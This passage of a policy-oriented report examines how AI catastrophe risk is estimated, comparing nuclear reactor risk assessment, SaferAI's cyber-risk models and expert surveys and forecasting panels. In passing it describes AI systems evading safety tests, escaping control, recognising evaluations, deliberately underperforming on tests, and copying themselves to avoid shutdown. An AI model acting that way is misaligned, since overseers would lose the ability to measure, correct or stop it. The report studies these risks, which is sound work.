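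Officials who have learned from medical or social trials to trust large samples could also trust the survey of 1,321 AI researchers too much. In a trial, more participants bring the result closer to the programme's true effect, but in the survey they would only give a more precise estimate of what AI researchers believe. If most of those researchers share a mistaken assumption, ten times as many answers would not correct it.

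The halo effect may not apply to AI. Spohn and colleagues found it with large benefits, which officials welcome. The ranking member who rejected Coxon's warning thought extreme predictions damage the credibility of the people who make them, so a high probability of extinction might make the research behind it look worse.

Officials probably give weight to effect size in AI forecasts too, which favours conditional forecasts such as the earlier example of a 15% risk without outside testing and 3% with it. The wording would also matter, because Spohn and colleagues found that officials were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points. "Cuts the risk by 80%" would therefore probably win more support than "cuts the risk by 12 percentage points", though both describe the same forecast.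 A fall from 0.5% to 0.1% is also an 80% cut, so an official who hears only the percentage change cannot tell a large reduction in risk from a tiny one.

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe may change policy less often than the Brazilian trials did, even when officials believe them. Reminder letters are cheap, bring in revenue and have few opponents, while a law that delays the release of AI models would cost powerful companies a lot of money.

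## Estimates built from parts, in reactor safety and in AI

When engineers have to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened, they can build a risk model from smaller failures that have happened. American nuclear regulators tried this in the 1970s, and their experience is a good test of whether a method that outsiders can inspect makes up for the lack of a track record.

### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

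In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published alarming estimates of the damage a worst-case reactor accident could do, but it had no good estimate of how likely one was. Some of the experts it asked refused to give a number, because doing so would imply that the probability could be calculated. According to Bartel's *WASH-1400* (2016), a history published by the AEC's successor, a contractor produced estimates in the 1960s that ranged from 1 in 100 million a year down to 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. The lowest implied that a reactor would run, on average, for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC traced the error to the difficulty of accounting for a single cause that disables several safety systems at once, and did not publish the work.

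In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed to calculate and combine the probabilities of many chains of component failures, but warned Hanauer that thin data might make the results inaccurate. About 60 people spent three years on the project, which became the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. The study was issued by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor safety from the AEC that year.

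Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. One, the event tree, starts with something going wrong, such as a large pipe breaking, and branches at each safety system that could then work or fail. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and the emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100. The chance of that sequence is 1 in a million per reactor-year. The team calculated the chances of the many sequences that could melt the core and added them up.

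A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes, until it reaches parts that fail often enough for analysts to have counted the failures. In the team's simplified example, the safety systems stop if they lose either their main power or the separate supply that runs the controls. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing at least one is about 2 in 1,000. Main power fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies those two probabilities.

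Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures is safe only if the failures are unrelated. If the grid has a 1-in-10 chance of failing and the generators have a 1-in-100 chance, multiplying gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that both fail. But if the storms that bring down the grid also flood the generators, so that the generators fail in 1 of every 10 outages, the true chance is 1 in 100. The team looked for these "common mode failures" at every stage, and allowing for them often raised its estimates considerably.

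Reactors had not been running long enough to supply most of the failure rates, so the team borrowed data from fossil-fuel power stations and chemical plants. Most of the rates were uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100. The team finally estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1-in-200 chance each year across the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980.

### The comparison with everyday risks

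In 1974, AEC chair Dixy Lee Ray gave Congress early results and compared the chance of a major accident to that of drawing four of a kind in poker twice. The final report's summary put an American's yearly chance of dying at 1 in 4,000 for car accidents, 1 in 2 million for lightning and 1 in 5 billion for reactor accidents. According to the summary, an accident killing 1,000 people somewhere among the 100 reactors was about as likely as a meteor strike killing the same number.

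These comparisons were easy to grasp, but they hid how differently the numbers were produced. Poker odds can be calculated exactly and road deaths can be counted, while the reactor figure came from a long calculation with uncertain inputs. The summary's charts had notes giving the reactor probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, but the table with the 1-in-5-billion figure had no such note. The charts also counted only deaths soon after an accident. The team expected an accident with a one-in-a-million yearly chance per reactor to cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over the next few decades.

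The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) says that some AEC officials had wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe. This may help explain the summary's confident tone. In 1977 Representative Morris Udall told the NRC of a "widespread belief" that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it.

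Lewis's group, which reported in September 1978, praised fault trees and recommended that regulators use them more. It also found that the team had understated its uncertainties, dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human error, and assumed that evacuations would go more smoothly than was realistic. The summary included conclusions about a hundred reactors, although the team had examined only two in detail.

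The reviewers could find these faults without waiting for an accident because Rasmussen's team had published its trees and failure rates. Nobody could check a gut estimate this way, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the summary and warned against using the absolute risk figures uncritically. It still thought the study offered important insights, but The New York Times ran the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study". Officials had oversold one result, and the whole method lost credibility just after independent reviewers had judged it sound.

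### Three Mile Island and the method's recovery

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators did not realize the reactor was losing cooling water, and part of its core melted. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks and human error mattered more than people had thought, and that the huge pipe breaks regulators planned for mattered less.

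The accident therefore supported the study's account of how reactors fail, but counted against its estimate of how often they do. Even if all 100 reactors had been running for the three and a half years between the report and the accident, which overstates the real number, the chance of a core melt in that time would have been under 2% at the study's rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years. At ten times that rate, it would have been about 16%, making the accident about nine times as likely. This is useful evidence, but it is a single event, and Three Mile Island was not one of the two plants the team had examined. Robert Budnitz, a member of Lewis's group who later ran the NRC's research office, said in 2015 that the study's frequencies were "more or less right" and that it had missed no important type of accident.

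After the accident the NRC paid for new work on earthquakes, fires and human error, the gaps that Lewis's group had pointed out. A German team applied similar techniques to a plant at Biblis and got similar results. In 1988 the NRC introduced a rule on total loss of alternating-current power, a danger that Rasmussen's team had identified 13 years earlier. The NRC formally endorsed the method, now called probabilistic risk assessment, in 1995.

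The NRC now uses such assessments alongside engineering judgment to find a plant's weak points and decide where safety work will do the most good. This requires less accuracy than proving that a plant is safe. If every failure rate in a study is too low by about the same factor, the total is too low, but accident sequences of similar length keep roughly the same ranking.

### The same approach applied to AI

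The European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) offer one approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Most of them work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage risks from AI.

Modellers first choose a scenario, such as a criminal gang using ransomware against small companies. They then calculate expected yearly harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. For example, 100 gangs that each make 20 attempts, succeed 5% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success would do $50 million of harm a year. If AI raised each of the four numbers by 20%, the harm would roughly double.

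The modellers estimate these numbers for a world without useful AI, relying on past attacks where they can. They split the chance that an attack succeeds into the chances of completing each step, such as breaking into a network and then taking control of more of its computers. For each step, they choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI systems, whose tasks resemble the work involved. They then pick one of its tasks and ask experts how likely a gang would be to complete the step using an AI system that can reliably do that task but nothing harder. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty to build a scale. When a better AI system appears, they can use its benchmark score to look up a new estimate of risk on that scale.

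The experts answer under the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first works alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a probability that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. The experts then discuss their reasons as a group and revise their answers privately. Researchers combine only the revised answers. Asking for the extremes as well as a best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence, which was severe among the national security officials Friedman tested.

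A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every part from that expert's ranges, and combines the values into a total. It repeats this many times, producing a spread of possible totals instead of a single number.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether their reviewers were paying attention. They secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one expert checking figures for attacks without AI, where he had real cases to compare them with.

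### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Even this scenario required each expert to make 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each, and then complete a second round.

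For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary security specialists with different backgrounds. They asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was lower for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the drop probably came from the ranges they gave. If an attack usually costs its victim $1 million but one in ten costs $20 million, the average is $2.9 million. A simulated expert that raises the usual cost to $1.2 million to account for AI, but leaves out the rare huge loss, lowers the average by more than half even though it predicts more damage from the usual attack.

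Murray and colleagues compared human and simulated experts on the small-company scenario. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. In those cases, an official who wanted to know how much AI had added to the risk would have got a very different answer depending on which group supplied the inputs.

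The human experts made mistakes too. One gave a value for attacks with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers could spot these mistakes because they had each separate answer, whereas a single overall guess would have hidden them. The researchers recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts find where they disagree.

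### How errors grow along a chain

Suppose a panel splits one route to an AI catastrophe into four steps, with the invented probabilities in the table. The panel thinks AI companies are as likely to be racing each other as not, so each estimate is the average of the probabilities with and without a race.

| Step | Panel's estimate | If companies are racing | If they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company builds an AI system with harmful goals | 40% | 70% | 10% |
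| Its tests miss them | 25% | 45% | 5% |
| The system escapes the company's control | 20% | 35% | 5% |
| Nobody contains it in time | 20% | 35% | 5% |
| All four | 0.4% | 3.9% | 0.001% |

Multiplying the panel's estimates gives 0.4%, which is too low to justify the $10 billion safety measure in the earlier example, where the probability had to be at least 1%. The true answer is 2% if all four estimates were too low by a factor of 1.5, and 0.08% if all four were too high by that factor. Few people would notice an error of that size in a single estimate, such as 20% instead of 30%, but over four estimates it produces a 25-fold range.

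Unrelated errors often cancel out. If each of four estimates is equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all four err in the same direction is 1 in 8. Experts who share an assumption, such as that companies will test their systems carefully, are much more likely to err in the same direction.

The panel's 0.4% is wrong even if every estimate in its column is right. Racing between companies makes all four steps more likely, just as a storm can take out both the grid and the generators. The chance of all four steps is 3.9% if companies are racing and almost zero if they are not, which averages about 1.9%. The panel instead multiplied the average for each step, which treats the steps as independent, and so put the risk below the threshold when it should have been above it.

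Modellers can avoid this by asking for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. If a company has already built a harmful system, companies are probably racing, so the chance that its tests miss the danger is 40% instead of 25%. The last two steps rise to about 35% each, and the product is again 1.9%. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for conditional probabilities, but the experts still have to adjust for the earlier steps in their heads. The researchers also leave out some connections, such as the likelihood that easier attacks would attract more attackers.

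They warn of another shared cause that could affect every AI risk model at once. If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or the system deliberately performs badly, all the estimates that depend on its test scores will be too low.

### Problems the modellers have not solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) sets out the field's main weaknesses, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Malcolm Murray, who led SaferAI's work, is one of the paper's main authors, so much of this criticism comes from the modellers themselves.

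Few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity or biology, and Murray and colleagues say one model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, so they turned to simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues worry that it is circular to use AI systems to judge how dangerous AI systems are, especially if more capable ones learn to recognize when they are part of an evaluation. They also expect policymakers to trust simulated experts less than human ones, even where they forecast just as well.

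SaferAI replies that its simulated experts behave sensibly in tests. They distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, they give higher estimates for more skilled attackers, and their reasoning closely matched that of one of two groups of human experts. These results show that the estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate. The five simulated experts also all came from one AI model, so their agreement adds little evidence.

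No list of scenarios is complete. Rasmussen's team admitted that it could not prove it had found every way a reactor might melt, but it knew that a large release of radioactivity required melted fuel, which narrowed the search. AI has no comparable requirement to narrow the search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current AI risk models therefore give only a lower bound. Murray and colleagues set the probability of unlisted routes to zero for simplicity, and argue that wholly new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That simplification is reasonable for estimating the risk from ransomware next year, but much less so for estimating the risk of a catastrophe by 2050.

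An official can still use a lower bound, provided the modellers have not overestimated the routes they listed. If those routes alone put the risk above the threshold for acting, finding more routes would only strengthen the case. If the total falls below the threshold, the official has learned little about whether it is safe to do nothing.

The method is also weakest for the most severe harms. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, so they can miss rare, enormous losses. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those losses separately. They think their approach could extend to loss of control over AI, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Loss of control has no past cases to supply a starting rate, and no agreed list of steps like the one cybersecurity analysts use.

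Splitting a scenario into finer steps would not solve this, and workshop participants warned that it can give "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. They preferred to build several models on different assumptions and compare them. Two models might produce very different estimates of total damage but the same result for which safety measure would help most, which is enough for many decisions.

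Rasmussen's team could count how often pumps and valves failed. AI modellers have few such counts, but they can start to collect them. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out parts of an attack. One of their models also predicts that once AI systems can do every task in a benchmark called BountyBench, the average gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt a victim's data. They expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice, but AI and defences are changing so quickly that it would be hard to prove what caused it.

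## Expert surveys and forecasting panels on AI catastrophe

Most collective estimates of AI catastrophe come from asking many people for a probability and combining their answers, without a risk model. Researchers have done this through a mass survey, a tournament, a structured debate and standing panels. The estimates range from a fraction of 1% to more than 20%, partly because researchers asked about different events.

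### The survey of AI researchers

The best-known estimate, a median of 5%, is now three years old. It comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues emailed about 18,500 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered each a $50 reward, and 15% responded.

Depending on the question's wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance. Using the lower figure, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6% to 91%, because the views of the 85% who didn't respond are unknown. The true share is probably far from both extremes. Grace and colleagues kept the invitations vague so that worried researchers would have no special reason to take part, and they checked for bias and found no sign of a large one.

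Respondents saw different, randomly assigned versions of the extinction question. The median estimate was 5% among those asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% among those asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause it. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Naming a mechanism may have made the danger easier to picture. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the first version left the median at 5%.

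The wording of the question also affected researchers' estimates of how soon AI would outperform people at every task. Some were asked how likely this was by certain years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Others were asked how many years it would take for the probability to reach certain levels, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecast for such AI moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median probability of extinction stayed at 5%. If respondents had based their estimates on how much time society has to prepare, the median should probably have risen. Some may have chosen 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth taking seriously".

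### The tournament of 2022

In March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find. Three months later the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, opened the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which was designed to get around these problems. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and most of the rest were experts on AI and other threats.

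The participants worked through four stages, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute. They refined their forecasts in discussion with teammates and wrote down the arguments on each side. Nobody could reward forecasters in 2100 for correctly predicting extinction, so the organizers used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted the answers of the other experts and superforecasters and scored higher the closer they came. The organizers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

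The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For AI-caused extinction, which the organizers defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, the medians were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will arrive soon enough to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant events but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This evidence covers only the worried participants, though. The superforecasters also had views to defend, and their forecasts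 of AI progress later proved less accurate.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of risk. Among the five AI experts with the best reciprocal scores, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Officials should be slow to trust those five more than the others, because someone can predict the group's answers well even if the whole group is wrong. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better mainly because they predicted each other well, which could reflect how much time they had spent discussing forecasts with each other.

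### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Some participants blamed the tournament's format for the lack of agreement. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant doubted that written comment threads were suited to such complex subjects. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

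In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly on the question. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and held video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

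The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of outside events, as policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. They also searched for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

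That average hides how such a finding, or its absence, would change each group's estimate. The sceptics thought the finding had only about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would become less worried if years passed without one. A test result is more persuasive to an official if both sides agreed in advance to treat it as evidence than if one side picked it out afterwards.

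### Two newer panels

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to track how their forecasts change. The institute launched it in June 2025, and experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). That is far longer than people spend on most polls, but far less time than the sceptics spent on the 2023 debate.

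The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports how likely the panel's experts, surveyed in May and June 2026, thought an AI catastrophe would be under slow and rapid AI progress. Catastrophe again means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Assuming slow progress, with AI remaining a capable assistant, their median forecast was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, it was 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100.

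To turn these into one estimate, an official needs the probability of rapid progress. An official who gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance, and slow progress the rest, would arrive at 4% by 2100. LEAP's experts estimated that 23% of panellists would later say that the rapid scenario best matched events. In 2025 the institute reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. The two are different, because someone certain that 23% of panellists would say so would also be certain that most would not. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out.

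The LEAP experts also gave a median probability of 62% that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Superforecasters therefore think such an event is likely, even though they give low probabilities of extinction.

The second panel used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. Experts judged the severity of risks in their own areas of expertise. The average probability of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments took no new measures. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as designing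 weapons or deceiving people.

These figures sound far more alarming than the tournament's, but Saeri and colleagues set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. They counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. Even if a government valued each life at only $1 million, a million deaths would be a $1 trillion loss, ten times the financial threshold. An expert who expected a single cyberattack costing over $100 billion could give a high probability without expecting anyone to die.

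When asked to assume "pragmatic" safety measures, the experts lowered the figure for dangerous capabilities to 12%. A minister would find it hard to cite this drop as the benefit of regulation, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

| Source | Event | Period | Group and statistic | Estimate |
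|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI | None | AI researchers, median | 5% |
| Same answers | Same | None | AI researchers, mean | 16.2% |
| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100 | AI experts, median | 12% |
| Same | Same | By 2100 | Superforecasters, median | 2.13% |
| Same | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | AI experts, median | 3% |
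| Same | Same | By 2100 | Superforecasters, median | 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023 debate | Extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, from AI | By 2100 | Concerned group, median | 20% |
| Same | Same | By 2100 | Sceptics, median | 0.12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Experts, median, if progress is slow | 2% |
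| Same | Same | By 2100 | Experts, median, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| Same | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage from AI | By 2050 | Experts, median | 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 Delphi | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities | By 2030 | Experts, mean, no new measures | 21.5% |

One person could give several of these answers without contradiction, because they concern different events. A future in which AI permanently holds power while billions of people live comfortably would count as a catastrophe in the survey of researchers but not in the 2023 debate.

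The Delphi and LEAP figures, 21.5% and 62%, look furthest apart but may reflect similar views. Most of the gap comes from the extra 20 years that the LEAP forecast covers. The LEAP experts thought that a major harm event, if it happened at all, had an even chance of coming by 2035, which implies roughly 31% by then. Both panels set a financial threshold of $100 billion, which was probably the easier threshold to reach in the Delphi study.

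People repeating these figures also lose track of what they measure or whose forecasts they are. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalls the tournament's medians for extinction from AI as 6% and 1%, but those are its medians for extinction from any cause. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament for a roughly 3% chance of extinction from AI, which is the AI experts' figure, and omit the superforecasters' 0.38%.

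### How the tournament's AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, four of the tournament's questions about AI progress had answers. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to what happened.

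| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, their combined probability would be about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. An official who initially gave each group a 50% chance of understanding AI progress better should now give the experts about 72%, based on each group's average forecast.

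Across all 38 questions with known answers, the experts and the other group were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about climate technology. Typical members of either group did worse than a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical member's, but it still did not clearly beat the extrapolation. The institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-run risk.

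A survey after the tournament suggests that expecting slow progress was not the only reason the superforecasters' estimate of extinction was low. Participants gave the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate had been nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high when both groups assumed AGI. The follow-up question didn't say that AI had to be the cause, so the increases may be slightly exaggerated.

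### Turning many estimates into one

The answers to a single question in Grace and colleagues' survey had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a journalist could accurately report either "one in twenty" or "one in six".

If five experts estimate the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 20% and 50%, the mean is 14.6% and the median is 2%. A third way to combine the estimates, the geometric mean of odds, gives 3.4%. This method converts each probability into odds by dividing the chance that the event happens by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.25. It then multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

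The rules respond very differently when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Rule | Original five | Lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | Highest rises from 50% to 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.6% | 14.6% | 24.6% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.4% | 0.9% | 18% |

The median is the best way to tell an official what a typical expert thinks, and one careless or strategic answer can't easily distort it. But it doesn't reflect how worried the most concerned experts are, which is a serious flaw when the harm would be enormous.

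The mean suits spending decisions because expected losses average in the same way as probabilities. As with the estimates Obama heard, an unweighted mean makes sense only if the official finds the experts' estimates equally plausible. In this example, the 50% estimate makes up more than two thirds of the total.

The geometric mean of odds makes most sense when the experts have all thought carefully and their errors are proportional, so that an estimate is as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. Estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of several uncertain steps often have errors of this kind. Very small answers can greatly lower the result, which is misleading if someone wrote "0.0001%" just to mean "no". A single answer of 0% makes the whole result zero.

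The choice of rule does not matter for the $10 billion safety measure in the earlier example, because all three results are above its 1% threshold. For the less effective version, which has a 10% threshold, only the mean would justify the spending. An official should therefore ask which rule the researchers used and whether they chose it before they saw the answers.

### Small probabilities and who answers

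People are poor at expressing very small probabilities, and a few large errors can greatly raise the mean. If the right answer is 0.1% but one respondent in twenty misreads the question and enters 50%, the mean is about 2.6% even if everyone else answers correctly. A reported mean of 2% or 3% may therefore be the result of a few respondents' confusion.

Grace and colleagues cite research from the tournament in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when participants saw examples of unlikely events expressed as odds. Experts and superforecasters should be less suggestible, since many already had considered views. Grace and colleagues add that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, so examples alone would probably not make their estimates fall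 drastically. Still, an effect a thousand times weaker would turn 5% into less than 0.01%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

There is no complete list of "AI risk experts" from which to draw a fair sample, so survey results also depend on who is recruited. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Before an event on AI risk at Harvard University, audience members answered a question adapted from Grace and colleagues' survey. Their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers in the earlier survey. People who choose to attend such an event are already unusually worried about extinction, though the small changes to the question and the two years between the surveys may also have contributed to the difference.

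The same problem affects more careful panels. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists have paid close attention to AI risk for years, which could make them better informed, more alarmed than the evidence justifies, or both. The tournament's AI experts put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while the LEAP experts put it at 10% even if progress is rapid. Experts may have become less worried between 2022 and 2026, but the difference could equally come from who joined each panel.

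The mix of people affects the combined estimate even when each group is well chosen. In the tournament, 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts answered the question about AI catastrophe. A median of all 118 would mostly reflect the superforecasters because there were more of them.

### What the disagreement should mean to an official

Some experts disagree because they lack information. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. An expert on training image classifiers may never have considered why an AI system might resist being shut down. An official can treat this kind of disagreement as temporary. The official can briefly present the experts with the best arguments on both sides, then ask for their estimates again. If the estimates change a lot, the first ones deserved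 little weight.

Other disagreements come from definitions and dates, and an official can often remove them by asking a more precise question. In the 2023 debate, the two groups were far apart on existential catastrophe by 2100. But they gave similar answers, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, when the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as AI halving the population or making life miserable. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. They differed much more on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

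For policymakers, this disagreement is about urgency. A long-term research programme on controlling AI makes sense whichever date is right, but an immediate halt to AI development is much harder to justify if the danger is four centuries away.

Differences in worldview remain even after people share information and agree on terms, and another few months of study will probably not settle them. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. These outlooks extend beyond AI. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war.

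An official can test a decision against both groups' estimates without waiting for the experts to agree. The estimates, 0.12% and 20%, fall on opposite sides of the 1% threshold for the safety measure, but both exceed the 0.01% threshold that applies if the loss is valued at $1,000 trillion.

When the tournament's organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the major threats to humanity, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the 2023 debate thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should bring the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

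## The case against using these probabilities, and a proposed replacement

The sceptics and the worried experts in the 2023 debate disagreed about the size of the risk, but both were willing to put a number on it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such numbers. They accept academics and companies using them, but object when a state restricts people because of a forecast it cannot explain.

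### No past cases, no theory and no score

In their view a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and none of them works for extinction from AI.

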